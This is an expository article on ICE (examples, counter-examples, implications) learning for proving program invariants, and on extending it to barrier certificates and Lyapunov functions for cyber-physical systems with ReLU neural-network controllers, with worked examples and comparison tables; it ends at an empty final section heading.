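# Extending ICE-style learned verification to cyber-physical and neural-network systems

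## How ICE learning proves a program correct, and what it assumes

ICE learning is a method for proving that a program never does what its designers have forbidden. It belongs to formal verification, the part of computer science that seeks mathematical proofs covering every possible run of a program, not just the runs somebody has tested. The method uses two pieces of software, a learner and a verifier. The learner guesses a candidate proof from a list of examples. The verifier checks the guess against the whole program and, if the guess fails, returns a concrete example of the failure, which goes onto the list before the learner guesses again. *ICE*, a 2014 conference paper by Garg, Löding and colleagues, introduced the method and its name, which stands for examples, counter-examples and implications.

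Guessing, checking and guessing again is a general method called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS). *Intelligent Formal Methods* (Neider, 2022) traces it to research on learning automata in the 1970s. ICE adds the implication, a kind of example that ordinary machine learning lacks. Engineers would like equally strong proofs for machines controlled by software, including those controlled partly by a neural network. How much of the method still works for such machines depends on the conditions that make it work for programs.

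### A loop and its invariant

Take a program of three lines, in which x holds a whole number:

```
x := 0
while x < 10:  x := x + 3
assert x <= 12
```

The last line is the specification, the formal statement of what the system must or must not do. It requires x to be at most 12 when the loop stops. This program is easy to check by hand, since x takes the values 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12 and then the loop stops. Most loops are harder to check because their inputs aren't fixed in advance. The number of passes varies with the input, and a single proof has to cover every possible number of passes.

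An inductive invariant proves that a program never reaches an unsafe state. It is a set of states that contains every initial state and no unsafe state, and from any state in the set, the program's next step leads to a state in the set. A state is a complete record of the program's variables, here the single number x. Garg (2015) explains in *Learning-Based Inductive Invariant Synthesis* why such a set is a proof. The program starts inside the set, and if it is inside after n steps, it is inside after n + 1. It therefore never leaves the set, and all the unsafe states are outside. When the set describes the states at the start of each pass through a loop, it is called a loop invariant.

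For the three lines above, the set "x ≤ 12" will do, and three checks confirm it:

- Start: the initial value 0 is in the set.
- Exit: the loop stops only when x ≥ 10, and the members of the set from 10 upwards are 10, 11 and 12, which all satisfy the assertion.
- Step: a pass happens only when x ≤ 9, and then x + 3 ≤ 12.

The set also contains −5 and 8, which the program never visits. This is harmless and usually helps, because a larger set tends to have a shorter description than the exact set of visited values, {0, 3, 6, 9, 12}.

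Each of the three checks is now a formula about numbers, called a verification condition, that doesn't involve repetition. An SMT solver (a program that decides whether a logical formula over numbers or other data has a solution) can search for a number that makes it false. Checking an invariant is therefore easier than finding one, which Garg calls the hardest aspect of program verification. Garg describes the usual practice of writing invariants by hand as cumbersome and tedious.

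### The search, round by round

The learner proposes a candidate invariant from the examples collected so far, without access to the program. Garg and colleagues argue that this is an advantage, because a program full of arrays and pointers is very hard to analyse as a whole, while the invariant that proves it correct may involve only two or three numbers. A learner that works from sample states avoids that analysis, and by favouring simple formulas it generalises from a few states to all of them. The verifier, called the teacher in the ICE papers, has the program and the specification and performs the three checks.

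Suppose the learner may propose the empty set, the set of all whole numbers, or any set of the form "x ≤ c". Where it has a choice, it puts c halfway between the largest number that it is keeping in and the smallest that must stay out, and rounds down. The search may then go like this:

| Round | Candidate | Failed check | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the empty set | start | 0 must be in |
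| 2 | all whole numbers | exit | 20 must be out |
| 3 | x ≤ 10 | step | if 8 is in, 11 must be in |
| 4 | x ≤ 15 | exit | 13 must be out |
| 5 | x ≤ 12 | none | none: proof found |

In the first round, the verifier returns a positive counterexample, a state that every invariant must contain. In the second, it returns a negative counterexample, x = 20, which no invariant may contain because the loop would violate the assertion if it stopped there. The third candidate passes the checks on start and exit, but one iteration of the loop takes the program from 8, which is in the set, to 11, which is not. The verifier then returns an implication counterexample, a pair of states (x, y) where the program steps from x to y, so any candidate containing x must also contain y.

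Given the pair (8, 11), the learner can either keep both states or drop 8. In the table it keeps both and tries 15, the midpoint of 11 and 20 rounded down. If it had dropped 8 and tried "x ≤ 4", the verifier would have returned another pair, perhaps (4, 7). The search would have taken longer but still ended at 12, because every threshold from 0 to 11 has a step leading out of it and every threshold above 12 includes a bad exit.

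### Honesty and progress

Earlier learning-based tools had only positive and negative examples, which cannot correctly express the fault found in round 3. The candidate "x ≤ 10" contains the starting value and admits no bad exit, so the only fault to report is the step from 8 to 11. To report it with a single labelled state, the verifier would have to declare that 8 is outside every invariant or that 11 is inside every invariant. Both statements are false, because the invariant {0, 3, 6, 9, 12} contains neither number and the invariant "x ≤ 12" contains both.

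The older tools picked one of the two labels without knowing whether it was right, which Garg and colleagues call cheating. On this loop, if 8 is labelled negative, a learner that proposes thresholds can no longer reach "x ≤ 12", the only threshold that works, and the search fails on a correct program. Labelling 11 as positive does no harm. But if the assertion is changed to x = 12, 11 becomes a state at which the loop stops and violates the specification, so labelling it positive makes the search fail. The verifier could guess well only if it already knew the right invariant, which is what the search is meant to find.

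A learner can get around this difficulty by running the program and recording the states it reaches. In this example, a run of four passes reaches 12, a positive example that rules out "x ≤ 10". The drawback is the amount of computation required. Bouajjani, Boutglay and Habermehl (2022) point out in *Data-driven Numerical Invariant Synthesis with Automatic Generation of Attributes* that learners without implications have to go back to the program, forwards from the start and backwards from the bad states, each time a candidate is not inductive.

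A C function from the ICE paper shows the same problem in a less artificial program. It searches an array of 100 cells for the value 1. A counter i runs through the cells, a flag j becomes 1 once the search has found the value, and a number p between 25 and 74 gives the index of a cell that holds it. The function ends by asserting j = 1, and the invariant that proves this is "if i > p, then j = 1". Short test runs give positive examples with small i, while the negative examples have i near 100 and j different from 1. A learner looking for a simple rule to separate them could easily choose "if i > 50, then j = 1", which fits every example but is not an invariant. The state with i = 50, j = 0 and p = 25 satisfies the rule, but the next pass can lead to i = 51 with j still 0, which violates it. The verifier can report this fault by returning the two states as a pair, without claiming anything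 else about either state.

An honest verifier never returns a counterexample that would rule out a correct invariant. A verifier makes progress if, for every failed candidate, it returns a counterexample that the candidate violates. If the verifier can return only positive and negative examples, it must give up one of these properties when a candidate's only fault is a step from a state inside it to a state outside it. Implications remove this conflict because the verifier can return the pair of states without labeling either one positive or negative.

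In the paper's notation, the program determines three sets, usually infinite: P, the states that every invariant must contain; N, the states that no invariant may contain; and R, the pairs (x, y) in which x leads to y. A candidate H is correct when P ⊆ H, N ∩ H is empty, and x ∈ H implies y ∈ H for every pair (x, y) in R. The learner has only a finite sample (E, C, I) of these sets, with E ⊆ P, C ⊆ N and I ⊆ R. The learner is consistent if each of its candidates meets the three conditions on the sample.

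A consistent learner never proposes the same candidate twice, because each refused candidate violates the counterexample returned with it. If the class of candidates is finite and contains a correct one, the learner must therefore eventually find a correct one, whichever counterexamples the verifier chooses. In the example, 20 thresholds remain after round 2, from 0 to 19, so the search can last at most 20 more rounds. Garg and colleagues call this guarantee strong convergence. They extend it to an infinite class by searching the class in finite portions, each allowing more complicated formulas and larger constants, so that the search eventually reaches any invariant the class contains. The argument relies on whole-number constants, so it does not settle whether the search terminates over the real numbers.

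If the program is wrong, the sample eventually becomes contradictory. Changing the assertion to x ≤ 11, for example, makes 12 a negative example. The verifier can then return the pairs (0, 3), (3, 6), (6, 9) and (9, 12) one after another, so any set that contains 0 must also contain 12. No candidate fits the sample, and the chain of pairs is the faulty run. Some errors can take very long to surface, and Bouajjani and colleagues note that the loop is not guaranteed to end in general.

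### Fitting a decision tree to states without labels

Pairs make the verifier's task easier but the learner's harder, because standard classification algorithms need a label for every example and the two states in a pair have none. The first ICE learner for numerical programs used an SMT solver. It fixed the shape of the formula, treated the coefficients as unknowns, added a Boolean unknown b(s) for each sample state s to represent "the candidate contains s", and wrote each pair (x, y) as the constraint b(x) ⇒ b(y). The solver then either found a formula that fit or showed that none of that shape existed. This method is exact, but the number of possible labellings grows exponentially with the number of pairs.

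Garg, Neider and colleagues adapted a much faster technique, decision-tree learning, in *Learning Invariants using Decision Trees and Implication Counterexamples*. Their learner is called ICE-DT. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions such as "is x ≤ 11?". Each answer leads to another question or to a leaf labeled "in" or "out". The whole tree is equivalent to a logical formula, which is what the verifier needs. The classical algorithm builds the tree from the top. It picks the question that best separates positive from negative examples, splits the examples by their answers, and repeats the process on each group, never revising an earlier choice.

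ICE-DT sorts the unlabelled states down the tree along with the labelled ones. When a group contains no negative examples, it becomes an "in" leaf, and all its unlabelled states become positive. When a group contains no positive examples, it becomes an "out" leaf, and all its unlabelled states become negative. After each decision, the algorithm follows the pairs (x, y) through the entire sample. If x has just become positive, so does y, and if y has just become negative, so does x. The algorithm uses these new labels when it builds the rest of the tree.

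Earlier labeling decisions never prevent the procedure from labeling the remaining states consistently. Suppose a leaf is about to make a state s positive, and s is the first member of a pair whose second member is already negative. When the second member became negative, propagation would have made s negative too, so s would not have reached the leaf without a label. The paper uses this to prove that the algorithm always ends with a tree that fits the whole sample, whichever questions it picks.

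The choice of questions still affects the size of the tree. After round 3, the sample contains 0 (positive), 20 (negative) and the unlabelled pair (8, 11). The questions "is x ≤ 8?" and "is x ≤ 11?" both separate 0 from 20 without error, so the classical measure scores them equally. The question "is x ≤ 11?" completes the tree with no further questions. The question "is x ≤ 8?" puts 8 in the same leaf as 0, which makes 8 positive, and the pair then makes 11 positive too. But 11 is in the other leaf with 20, so the tree needs a second question to separate them.

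The paper proposes two corrections. One adjusts the entropy, the classical measure of how mixed a group is (0 when all labels agree, 1 for an even mixture), by estimating the probability r that a random state of the group is positive. It supposes that the first member of a pair is positive with probability r, that the second is certainly positive if the first is, and that the second is otherwise positive with probability r again. With p positive examples, n negative ones and i pairs, this gives

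i·r² + (p + n − i)·r − p = 0.

In the sample above, p = n = i = 1, so r² + r − 1 = 0 and r ≈ 0.62. Without the pair, r would be 0.5.

The other correction is based on the observation that successful learners had nearly always put both members of a pair in or both out. ICE-DT therefore adds a penalty for each pair that a question splits. The penalty is 1 minus the product of two shares, that of negatives among the labelled states on the first member's side and that of positives among those on the second's. The penalty is small when the first side is mostly negative and the second mostly positive, since a pair is satisfied whenever its first member is out. For splitting (8, 11) at 8, the penalty is the full 1.

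Garg and colleagues then compared both versions with the constraint-solving learner on just over 50 small programs, most of them from earlier papers, with a 60-second limit for each.

| | Constraint solving | Tree, adjusted entropy | Tree, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs unsolved after 60 s | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total time on the programs that constraint solving solved | 244 s | 57 s | 49 s |
| Program cggmp05 | 51.1 s | 4.6 s | 7.2 s |
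| Program ex23.v | 48.7 s | 1.0 s | 4.1 s |
| Program array | 0.5 s | 6.3 s | 1.4 s |
| Program inc | 1.7 s | 6.5 s | 4.9 s |

That the trees solved everything surprised their makers, who had not expected a heuristic to converge so reliably. The factor of five in total time deserves more caution. Two programs, cggmp05 and ex23.v, account for some 100 of the 244 seconds, on many easy programs all three learners needed less than a second, and on a few the constraint solver was clearly faster. It also worked with a slightly different verifier. The trees coped better with clutter: when the experimenters added three irrelevant variables to the program cegar2, the constraint solver, which had needed 9.5 seconds before, ran out of time, and the trees took 5.9 and 2.0 seconds. (CPAchecker, a conventional tool that analyses the program text and learns nothing, proved the cluttered version in 0.6 seconds.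 It also timed out on five other programs and reported errors in a good many correct ones.)

In this experiment, the verifier returned an implication pair only when it could find no positive or negative counterexample, but on the program inc the penalty version still ended with 100 pairs in a sample of 108 items. A third version of the tree learner, which ignored the pairs when choosing its questions, built trees about 20 per cent larger and never finished on some simple programs.

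### Several annotations at once

An implication pair connects one state to one other, but a proof in several parts can need to connect more. When one function calls another, the caller's proof depends on both the caller's precondition and the called function's postcondition, and a fully automatic tool has to find both. D'Souza, Ezudheen and colleagues (2017), in *Horn-ICE Learning for Synthesizing Invariants and Contracts*, therefore let the verifier return longer conditionals, such as "if state c₁ is in this annotation and state c₂ is in that one, then c₃ must be in a third." A conditional with any number of conditions and at most one conclusion is called a Horn clause, and an implication pair is the case with a single condition. In one of their examples, two threads run at the same time and change x and y, which both start at 0, and the specification requires x ≤ y when both threads have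 finished. If the learner starts by allowing every state at the end of each thread, the verifier can return x = 2, y = 1 as a counterexample. This state has to be removed from the set for the end of one thread or the other, but the counterexample does not determine which. The tree learner has a similar choice when it rejects the conclusion of a clause with two conditions, because it must then make one of the conditions fail and either would do. The extended algorithm still runs in polynomial time and still finds a fitting tree whenever one exists.

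Accounts differ on which programs plain pairs can handle. Garg and colleagues claim that they work for programs with several loops, including nested ones. Neider, one of Garg's co-authors, wrote eight years later that the invariants must be independent of one another, which would exclude both nested loops and loops in sequence. The thesis *Learning Invariants for Verification of Programs and Control Systems* limits plain pairs to linear clauses, which have at most one unknown set among their conditions. This looks like the most exact account. Under that limit, plain pairs can handle nested loops, because a step from an outer loop into an inner one starts from one unknown set, however deep the nesting. They can't handle a call to a function with an unknown contract, because the contract adds a second unknown set.

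### Physical systems and neural networks

A cyber-physical system is a physical process together with the software that senses and controls it. Examples include a car with cruise control and an aircraft on autopilot. The system's state includes the software's variables and continuously varying physical quantities such as speed or temperature.

Engineers call the physical process the plant. The laws of physics determine how its state changes, and it accepts an input from outside, such as the force of a motor or the angle of a rudder. The controller is the software that reads the state, or a measurement of it, and computes the next input.

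The plant and controller together form the closed loop. The controller's input to the plant changes the plant's state, and the new state changes the next input. Safety is a property of the whole loop, so proving the controller correct on its own makes little sense. A controller that works on one aircraft may crash another.

Many controllers now contain a learned component, whose behaviour comes from fitting a model to data. This component is usually a neural network. A ReLU network consists of weighted sums and the function max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. A unit that computes a weighted sum and applies this function to it is called a neuron. Because the network uses only these two operations, it is piecewise linear, meaning that its graph consists of flat pieces that meet at kinks. Linear arithmetic describes each piece completely.

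A plant with a single number x as its state is enough to show all of this at work. Let x be the distance of some machine from its set point, and let the plant follow the rule

next x = 1.2·x + u,

where u is the controller's input. Without control, a distance of 1 grows to more than 2 in four steps. The controller is a ReLU network with two neurons,

u = −1.6·max(0, x) + 0.7·max(0, −x).

For x ≥ 0, only the neuron max(0, x) contributes, and the closed loop takes x to −0.4·x. For x < 0, only max(0, −x) contributes, and the closed loop takes x to 0.5·x. Suppose x starts between 0 and 1, and the specification forbids |x| ≥ 2.

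The ICE loop works the same way on this system as on the program. A learner that proposes intervals might begin with the set of initial states, 0 ≤ x ≤ 1. This candidate contains no unsafe state, but it is not inductive, so the verifier returns the pair (1, −0.4). The learner can then propose −0.4 ≤ x ≤ 1. From states in this interval above 0, the next state lies between −0.4 and 0; from states below 0, it lies between −0.2 and 0. No transition leaves the interval, so it proves that the system always stays safe.

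### Four assumptions

The example went smoothly because it met four conditions that ICE learning makes about any system.

ICE learning assumes that the verifier knows the exact step from one state to the next. This is nearly automatic for a program, since the text of the loop defines the step, but for a plant somebody has to measure it. If the true growth factor in the example is 1.1 rather than 1.2, the machine goes from 1 to −0.5, which lies outside the interval −0.4 ≤ x ≤ 1. The machine remains safe, but the proof does not show this because it assumed a growth factor of 1.2. An inexact step can also violate honesty, because a pair that does not correspond to a real step can rule out a correct invariant.

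The specification is a formula, such as "x ≤ 12" or "|x| ≥ 2 is forbidden", that defines exactly which states are unsafe. Without such a definition, the verifier cannot produce negative counterexamples.

ICE learning assumes that a computer can carry out the check without help. Bouajjani and colleagues point out that linear formulas over whole numbers meet this requirement because their logic is decidable, meaning a solver can always determine whether such a formula holds. A checker is sound if it never accepts a false claim and complete if it always settles the question, and the original form of ICE requires both. Neider counts this among the method's drawbacks, since products of variables, formulas about all cells of an array, and programs that rearrange their own memory quickly lead outside the decidable logics. The checker may then fail to prove a correct claim without finding a concrete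 state to give the learner. A modified scheme instead gives the learner weaker facts about the failed attempt, called non-provability information.

ICE learning assumes that the learner's class of candidates contains an invariant and that the learner fits every example exactly. If the assertion in the three-line program is changed to x = 12, no threshold works, because any set "x ≤ c" that contains 12 also contains 10, where the loop stops and violates the assertion. The program is correct, but the learner runs out of candidates. It would need another kind of question, such as whether 3 divides x. Bouajjani and colleagues consider finding suitable questions the crucial issue for learners of this type, and they generate the questions from the sample instead of listing all those of a fixed form. Ordinary machine learning tolerates some errors on its examples, often deliberately, because a model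 that fits every example exactly may do worse on new ones. ICE-DT had to disable this tolerance, because a learner that misses even one example can receive the same counterexample repeatedly and make no progress. Neider concluded that neural networks are unsuitable candidates because they are typically too complex for the verifier to reason about.

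## Invariants for physical motion: barrier certificates and Lyapunov functions

The definition of an inductive invariant does not require states to be whole numbers. As Ratschan (2017) points out in *Converse Theorems for Safety and Barrier Certificates*, specialists in dynamical systems have long used the same idea under the name "positively invariant set". For a physical system, the set has to be written down differently. The states form a continuum, so a formula has to define a boundary through them, and control engineers usually define it with a function.

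### The sign of a function

A barrier certificate is a function B that assigns a number to every state. The states with B(x) ≤ 0 form the candidate invariant. Let f(x) be the state that follows x in the closed loop. For a system that moves in steps, B has to meet three conditions:

- Start: B(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state x.
- Separation: B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x.
- Step: if B(x) ≤ 0, then B(f(x)) ≤ 0.

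The verifier performed these same three checks on the program loop. If the third fails, some state x has B(x) ≤ 0 and B(f(x)) > 0, and the pair (x, f(x)) is an implication counterexample in the ICE sense.

The translation also works in the other direction. Given any inductive invariant, let B be −1 on its members and 1 everywhere else, and B meets all three conditions. In discrete time a barrier certificate is therefore an inductive invariant in another notation, and an honest verifier can treat it as one. (The signs are a matter of taste. Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, put the safe states where B ≥ 0.)

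### A controller with a limited push

The controller in the earlier example pushed harder the further the machine strayed, without any limit. Real motors have a maximum force. A different network with two neurons respects one:

u = 1 − max(0, x + 1) + max(0, x − 1).

This equals −clip(x, −1, 1), where clip leaves a number between −1 and 1 unchanged and replaces anything beyond by the nearer of the two limits. With the same plant as before, the closed loop is

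next x = 1.2·x − clip(x, −1, 1).

Within a distance of 1 from the set point, the controller cancels most of the error and the next state is 0.2·x. Further out, on the positive side, the next state is 1.2·x − 1. At x = 5 the controller's push exactly offsets the growth, because 1.2·5 − 1 = 5. The machine returns toward the set point if it starts below 5 and moves further and further away if it starts above 5. The negative side is symmetric. Suppose x starts anywhere between −2 and 2, and the specification forbids |x| ≥ 6.

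Suppose the learner proposes sets of the form |x| ≤ c, which correspond to B(x) = |x| − c. The start condition requires c ≥ 2 and separation requires c < 6. A cautious learner would try c = 2 and succeed at once, since the set of initial states is already an invariant here. A learner that prefers large sets has a longer search:

| c | Result of the step check |
|---|---|
| 5.5 | fails with the pair (5.5, 5.6) |
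| 5.6 | fails with the pair (5.6, 5.72) |
| 5.72 | fails with the pair (5.72, 5.864) |
| 5.864 | fails with the pair (5.864, 6.0368) |
| 3.75 | passes |

The learner responds to each of the first three pairs by keeping both states in the set. The fourth pair ends in 6.0368, which is unsafe and must be excluded. Since 5.864 leads there, it must be excluded too, and the same reasoning applied backwards along the chain rules out 5.72, 5.6 and 5.5. So c must be at least 2 and below 5.5, and the learner tries the midpoint, 3.75. One step from that set takes the machine no further than 1.2·3.75 − 1 = 3.5, so |x| ≤ 3.75 is an inductive invariant.

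The chain of pairs gets longer as a candidate's edge gets closer to 5. The distance from 5 grows by a factor of 1.2 at each step, so a machine released at 5.001 takes 38 steps to reach the unsafe zone. After 30 steps it is only at about 5.24, and a simulation that stopped there would appear safe. The search may also never end, because c is a real number. A learner that lowered c from 5.5 to 5.25, then to 5.125, and kept halving the reduction would never reach 5, even though every value from 2 to 5 works.

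### Motion without a next state

A discrete-time proof covers only the instants at which the model takes a step, but a real machine keeps moving between steps. Engineers usually describe this motion with a differential equation, which gives the state's rate of change at each moment. Such a system has no next state, so the verifier cannot return a pair consisting of a state and its successor.

One could pair each state with the state a second later, but that requires solving the equation, which is rarely possible exactly. Ratschan makes the general point that checking a set directly for invariance still means computing where trajectories go. Prajna and Jadbabaie, in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, avoided this in 2004 by looking at the rate at which B changes. If the state moves at the velocity f(x), the chain rule gives

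dB/dt = ∇B(x) · f(x),

where ∇B is the gradient, the list of B's slopes in each direction. Both factors come straight from the formulas for B and f. The start and separation conditions stay as they were, and the step condition becomes: dB/dt < 0 at every state where B(x) = 0. A trajectory that left the set would have to take B from zero or below to a positive value. It would have to pass through zero on the way up, and at zero B is always falling.

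A continuous version of the example changes at the rate 0.2·x − clip(x, −1, 1), which is again zero at x = 5. The candidate B(x) = x² − c² describes the same intervals without the kink of |x| at zero. At the boundary x = c, for c above 1, dB/dt = 2c(0.2c − 1). With c = 5.5 this is +1.1, so the candidate fails. The counterexample is the single point x = 5.5 and the inequality it violates. With c = 3.75 the rate is −1.875, so the candidate passes.

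The counterexample at 5.5 excludes every B that is zero and rising along the motion at that point. It therefore constrains a function's value and slope, whereas ICE's three kinds of example place a state inside the invariant, place it outside, or tie it to another state. A decision tree that sorts states into "in" and "out" has no slope to correct, so learners for continuous motion propose functions with adjustable parameters, sometimes neural networks, and use the counterexample to adjust them. *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems* (Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues, 2018) does this for a model of a car that a neural network steers along a path. Its procedure starts a new simulation at each counterexample and turns the simulated states into further constraints on the function.

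The boundary condition uses a strict inequality because the weak one does not guarantee safety on its own. Prajna and Jadbabaie's original theorem required only dB/dt ≤ 0 where B = 0, and Prajna's thesis, *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification* (2005), gives a counterexample. Let x move to the right at constant speed 1, start at −1 or below, and be unsafe from 1 upwards. The function B(x) = x³ is negative on the initial states and positive on the unsafe ones. B is zero only at x = 0, where its slope is also zero, so dB/dt = 0 there and the weak condition holds. Yet a system that starts at −1 reaches the unsafe state 1 in two seconds. The thesis therefore requires dB/dt < 0 where B = 0. It also gives an alternative that keeps the weak inequality but requires a nonzero gradient along the boundary and a velocity that doesn't change too abruptly from one state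 to the next.

Later work still uses the weak version. *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* (Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate, 2020) gives it as the definition, and its solver query looks for a boundary point with dB/dt > 0. For x³ there is no such point, so a verifier that ran exactly this query would accept a false proof. This doesn't mean the published certificates are wrong, because the training method pushes dB/dt below zero near the boundary. But the soundness of the loop then depends on how the learner is trained, when it should depend on the verifier alone.

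Every safe system has an inductive invariant, namely the set of all states it can reach, but Ratschan notes that some safe systems have no strict barrier certificate. The simplest example is a machine that never moves. Any continuous B that is negative where the machine stands and positive in the unsafe zone must be zero somewhere between. The strict condition requires dB/dt < 0 there, but dB/dt is 0 because the machine never moves. Even a slight drift toward the unsafe zone, however, would eventually carry the machine into it.

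Ratschan proves that such fragility is the main obstacle. He calls a system robustly safe if it stays safe even when its velocity deviates from the model by some small fixed amount at every moment. A robustly safe system has a barrier certificate, provided that the safe states form a bounded region and the initial and unsafe sets don't touch, even at their edges. The theorem also assumes a smooth law of motion. A ReLU controller puts kinks in that law, so the theorem as it stands does not cover the continuous version of the example, although that example has a certificate.

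### Lyapunov functions

Control engineers were using certificates long before barrier certificates, mostly to prove that a system settles down. A Lyapunov function V behaves like stored energy. It is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and it decreases as the system moves, so the system has to approach the target. With the target placed at 0, the two kinds of certificate compare as follows:

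| | Barrier certificate B | Lyapunov function V |
|---|---|---|
| What it proves | the system never reaches an unsafe state | a system that starts near 0 settles there |
| Values | B ≤ 0 on initial states, B > 0 on unsafe states | V(0) = 0, V > 0 at all other states |
| Discrete time | if B(x) ≤ 0, then B(f(x)) ≤ 0 | V(f(x)) < V(x) for all x except 0 |
| Continuous time | dB/dt < 0 wherever B = 0 | dV/dt < 0 for all x except 0 |

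The Lyapunov conditions don't depend on whether a state belongs to a particular set, so a counterexample is always a single state at which V fails to decrease, in both discrete and continuous time. Computer scientists use a similar function to prove that programs terminate. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes these functions, Lyapunov functions and invariants as three cases of one method, which involves finding a function of the state that satisfies certain inequalities and then using a general theorem to establish the desired property. For the three-line program, the function 12 − x proves that the loop terminates, because it decreases by 3 on every pass and never goes below zero.

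In the discrete example, V(x) = |x| decreases at every step while x is nonzero and between −5 and 5. This proves that a machine starting between −2 and 2 comes to rest at its set point. It also proves safety, because for any c below 5, a state with |x| ≤ c can only lead to another such state, so the set |x| ≤ c is an invariant. No Lyapunov function works for the whole line, since a machine released at 6 never returns to the set point.

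Safety doesn't always come from stability. A satellite, for example, can circle forever without settling anywhere and never hit anything. Peruffo and colleagues add that the Lyapunov method works only if the initial states lie around a stable resting point, and that the search for V doesn't use the unsafe states. When a design needs both safety and stability, their conditions can conflict. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) lists meeting both at once, with an uncertain model, among the open problems for controllers that learn by trial and error.

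### Replacing the implication

The barrier condition for discrete time is awkward for a learner that works with formulas. Suppose it uses a template, a formula with unknown coefficients, such as B(x) = a·|x| − b. The pair (5.5, 5.6) then requires

5.5a − b > 0 or 5.6a − b ≤ 0.

Each half is a linear inequality in a and b, and software can solve large systems of these quickly. The "or" makes the problem harder because it can leave a gap in the permitted values. With a = 1, for example, b must be either below 5.5 or at least 5.6, so 5.4 and 5.7 are allowed but their average, 5.55, is not. Choosing which half to satisfy for each of thirty pairs gives up to 2³⁰ combinations, more than a billion.

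The usual remedy is to drop the "if" and demand that B never increase:

B(f(x)) ≤ B(x) for every x.

Any B that satisfies this also satisfies the implication, because a value that starts at or below zero and never increases stays at or below zero. The pair now gives one inequality, 5.6a − b ≤ 5.5a − b, and each further pair adds another. The solutions form a convex set, so the average of any two solutions is also a solution. In continuous time, the corresponding condition is dB/dt ≤ 0 everywhere, not only on the boundary.

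If B may be any function, the stronger requirement that B never increase excludes no inductive invariant. For any inductive invariant, B can be 0 on the invariant and 1 outside it. Transitions from inside the invariant stay inside, so B remains 0, and transitions from outside cannot raise B above 1.

With a fixed template, a single pair can rule out every certificate. Here the pair's inequality simplifies to 0.1a ≤ 0, but a must be positive for B to separate the initial states from the unsafe ones. This eliminates even |x| − 3.75, which describes a correct invariant. In ICE terms, the pair was valid, but the learner drew a stronger constraint from it than it implies. The inequality fails because the machine runs away beyond 5, so any function that grows with distance also grows along the motion. The original condition allows this growth because it does not constrain states outside the invariant.

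A richer template can make the stronger condition satisfiable. The function min(|x|, 5) − 3.75 meets it everywhere because it stops growing at |x| = 5. Among polynomials, no quadratic works, but 50x² − x⁴ − 300 does if the model covers only states with |x| ≤ 6.2. This polynomial rises until |x| = 5 and falls after that, so its value decreases both when the machine is returning and when it is running away. No polynomial of any degree works on the whole line, because a machine released at 6 goes off to infinity, where a nonconstant polynomial either grows without limit or falls below zero, and the conditions forbid both. Prajna observed more generally, for continuous time, that the convex condition is conservative among certificates of bounded complexity.

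Researchers accept this drawback because the convex form lets them avoid repeated guessing. If the dynamics and the template are polynomial, a solver can look for coefficients that turn each condition into a sum of squares, an expression such as (x − y)² + (2y)² that can't be negative. It then finds the certificate and the proof together. The software tool *PRoTECT* (2024) does this for discrete-time systems using the condition B(f(x)) ≤ B(x), and the resulting guarantee has no time limit. Peruffo and colleagues object that such solvers compute with rounded numbers, so the result needs a separate exact check before it counts as a proof.

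In one of Prajna's examples, a barrier certificate proves safety where simulation can't. The system has two state variables, and its set of initial states contains an unstable equilibrium. The closer a trajectory starts to the equilibrium, the longer it takes to move away, so no finite simulation time is enough to cover every trajectory. The certificate, a polynomial of degree four, separates all of them from the unsafe region.

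Some conditions fall between the implication and the strongest condition. One is B(f(x)) ≤ λ·B(x) for a fixed λ ≥ 0, which is still linear in the coefficients of B. For continuous time, *Exponential-Condition-Based Barrier Certificate Generation for Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems* (2013) gives a family of conditions that also depends on one number λ, some much less restrictive than others. *Barrier Certificates Revisited* (2013) explains why so many variants exist. The ideal condition requires only that B be at most zero on every reachable state and positive on every unsafe one, but in general nobody can check that directly. Every usable condition is therefore stronger than necessary, and the aim is to find one that adds as little extra restriction as possible.

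No fixed λ makes |x| − 3.75 satisfy the condition in the example. At x = 0 the machine stays put and B is negative, which requires λ ≤ 1. The step from 5.5 to 5.6 takes B from 1.75 to 1.85, which requires λ to be about 1.06 or more. A multiplier that varies with the state does work, for instance 1 up to a distance of 5 and 1.2 beyond. But then the multiplier and B are both unknown, and because the condition contains their product, the problem is no longer convex. Prajna alternated between the two, holding one fixed while solving for the other. Each round is an easy problem, but the process may stop short of the best solution.

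### Motion with switches

Many machines are hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden changes in the laws governing that motion. In a room with a thermostat, for example, the temperature changes continuously while the heater switches on and off. A hybrid system has a finite number of modes, each with its own law of motion. Each possible switch between modes has a guard, the set of states in which the switch may happen, and a reset, which defines how the switch changes the state. For example, a switch might set a timer to zero and leave the temperature unchanged.

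A certificate for a hybrid system has one function for each mode. While the system stays in a mode, that mode's function must meet the continuous-time condition. When the system switches from mode l in state x to mode m in state x′, B_l(x) ≤ 0 must imply B_m(x′) ≤ 0. A verifier therefore returns a single state when the continuous-time condition fails and an implication pair (x, x′) when the switching condition fails. Prajna and Jadbabaie's convex version replaces the implication with B_m(x′) ≤ λ·B_l(x), where λ is fixed in advance. With λ = 0, every switch must land inside the invariant, even a switch from a state that the system never reaches.

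The example with the limited push is a small hybrid system with three modes, for x below −1, between −1 and 1, and above 1. Switching between modes does not change x, and one function worked for all three. Each additional neuron in a ReLU network can add more such modes.

Prajna tried the alternating method on a system with two modes and three continuous variables. In one mode, the system runs without control. When the first variable gets too large, the system switches to the other mode, where a controller acts until the state is back near zero. The task was to prove that this variable never exceeds 5 in absolute value under any outside disturbance of size at most 1.

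| Round | Held fixed | Solved for | Disturbance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | multiplier, at 0 | B | up to 0.005 |
| 2 | B | multiplier | up to 0.625 |
| 3 | multiplier | B | up to 1 |

The method begins with a deliberately small disturbance, so the jump after the first round doesn't measure how much the convex condition weakens the result. The second round kept the functions from the first and changed only the multiplier, so certificates found for the small disturbance also proved safety against one 125 times as large. Prajna also cites a successful application to a NASA life support system with six modes and ten continuous variables.

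### What no procedure can decide

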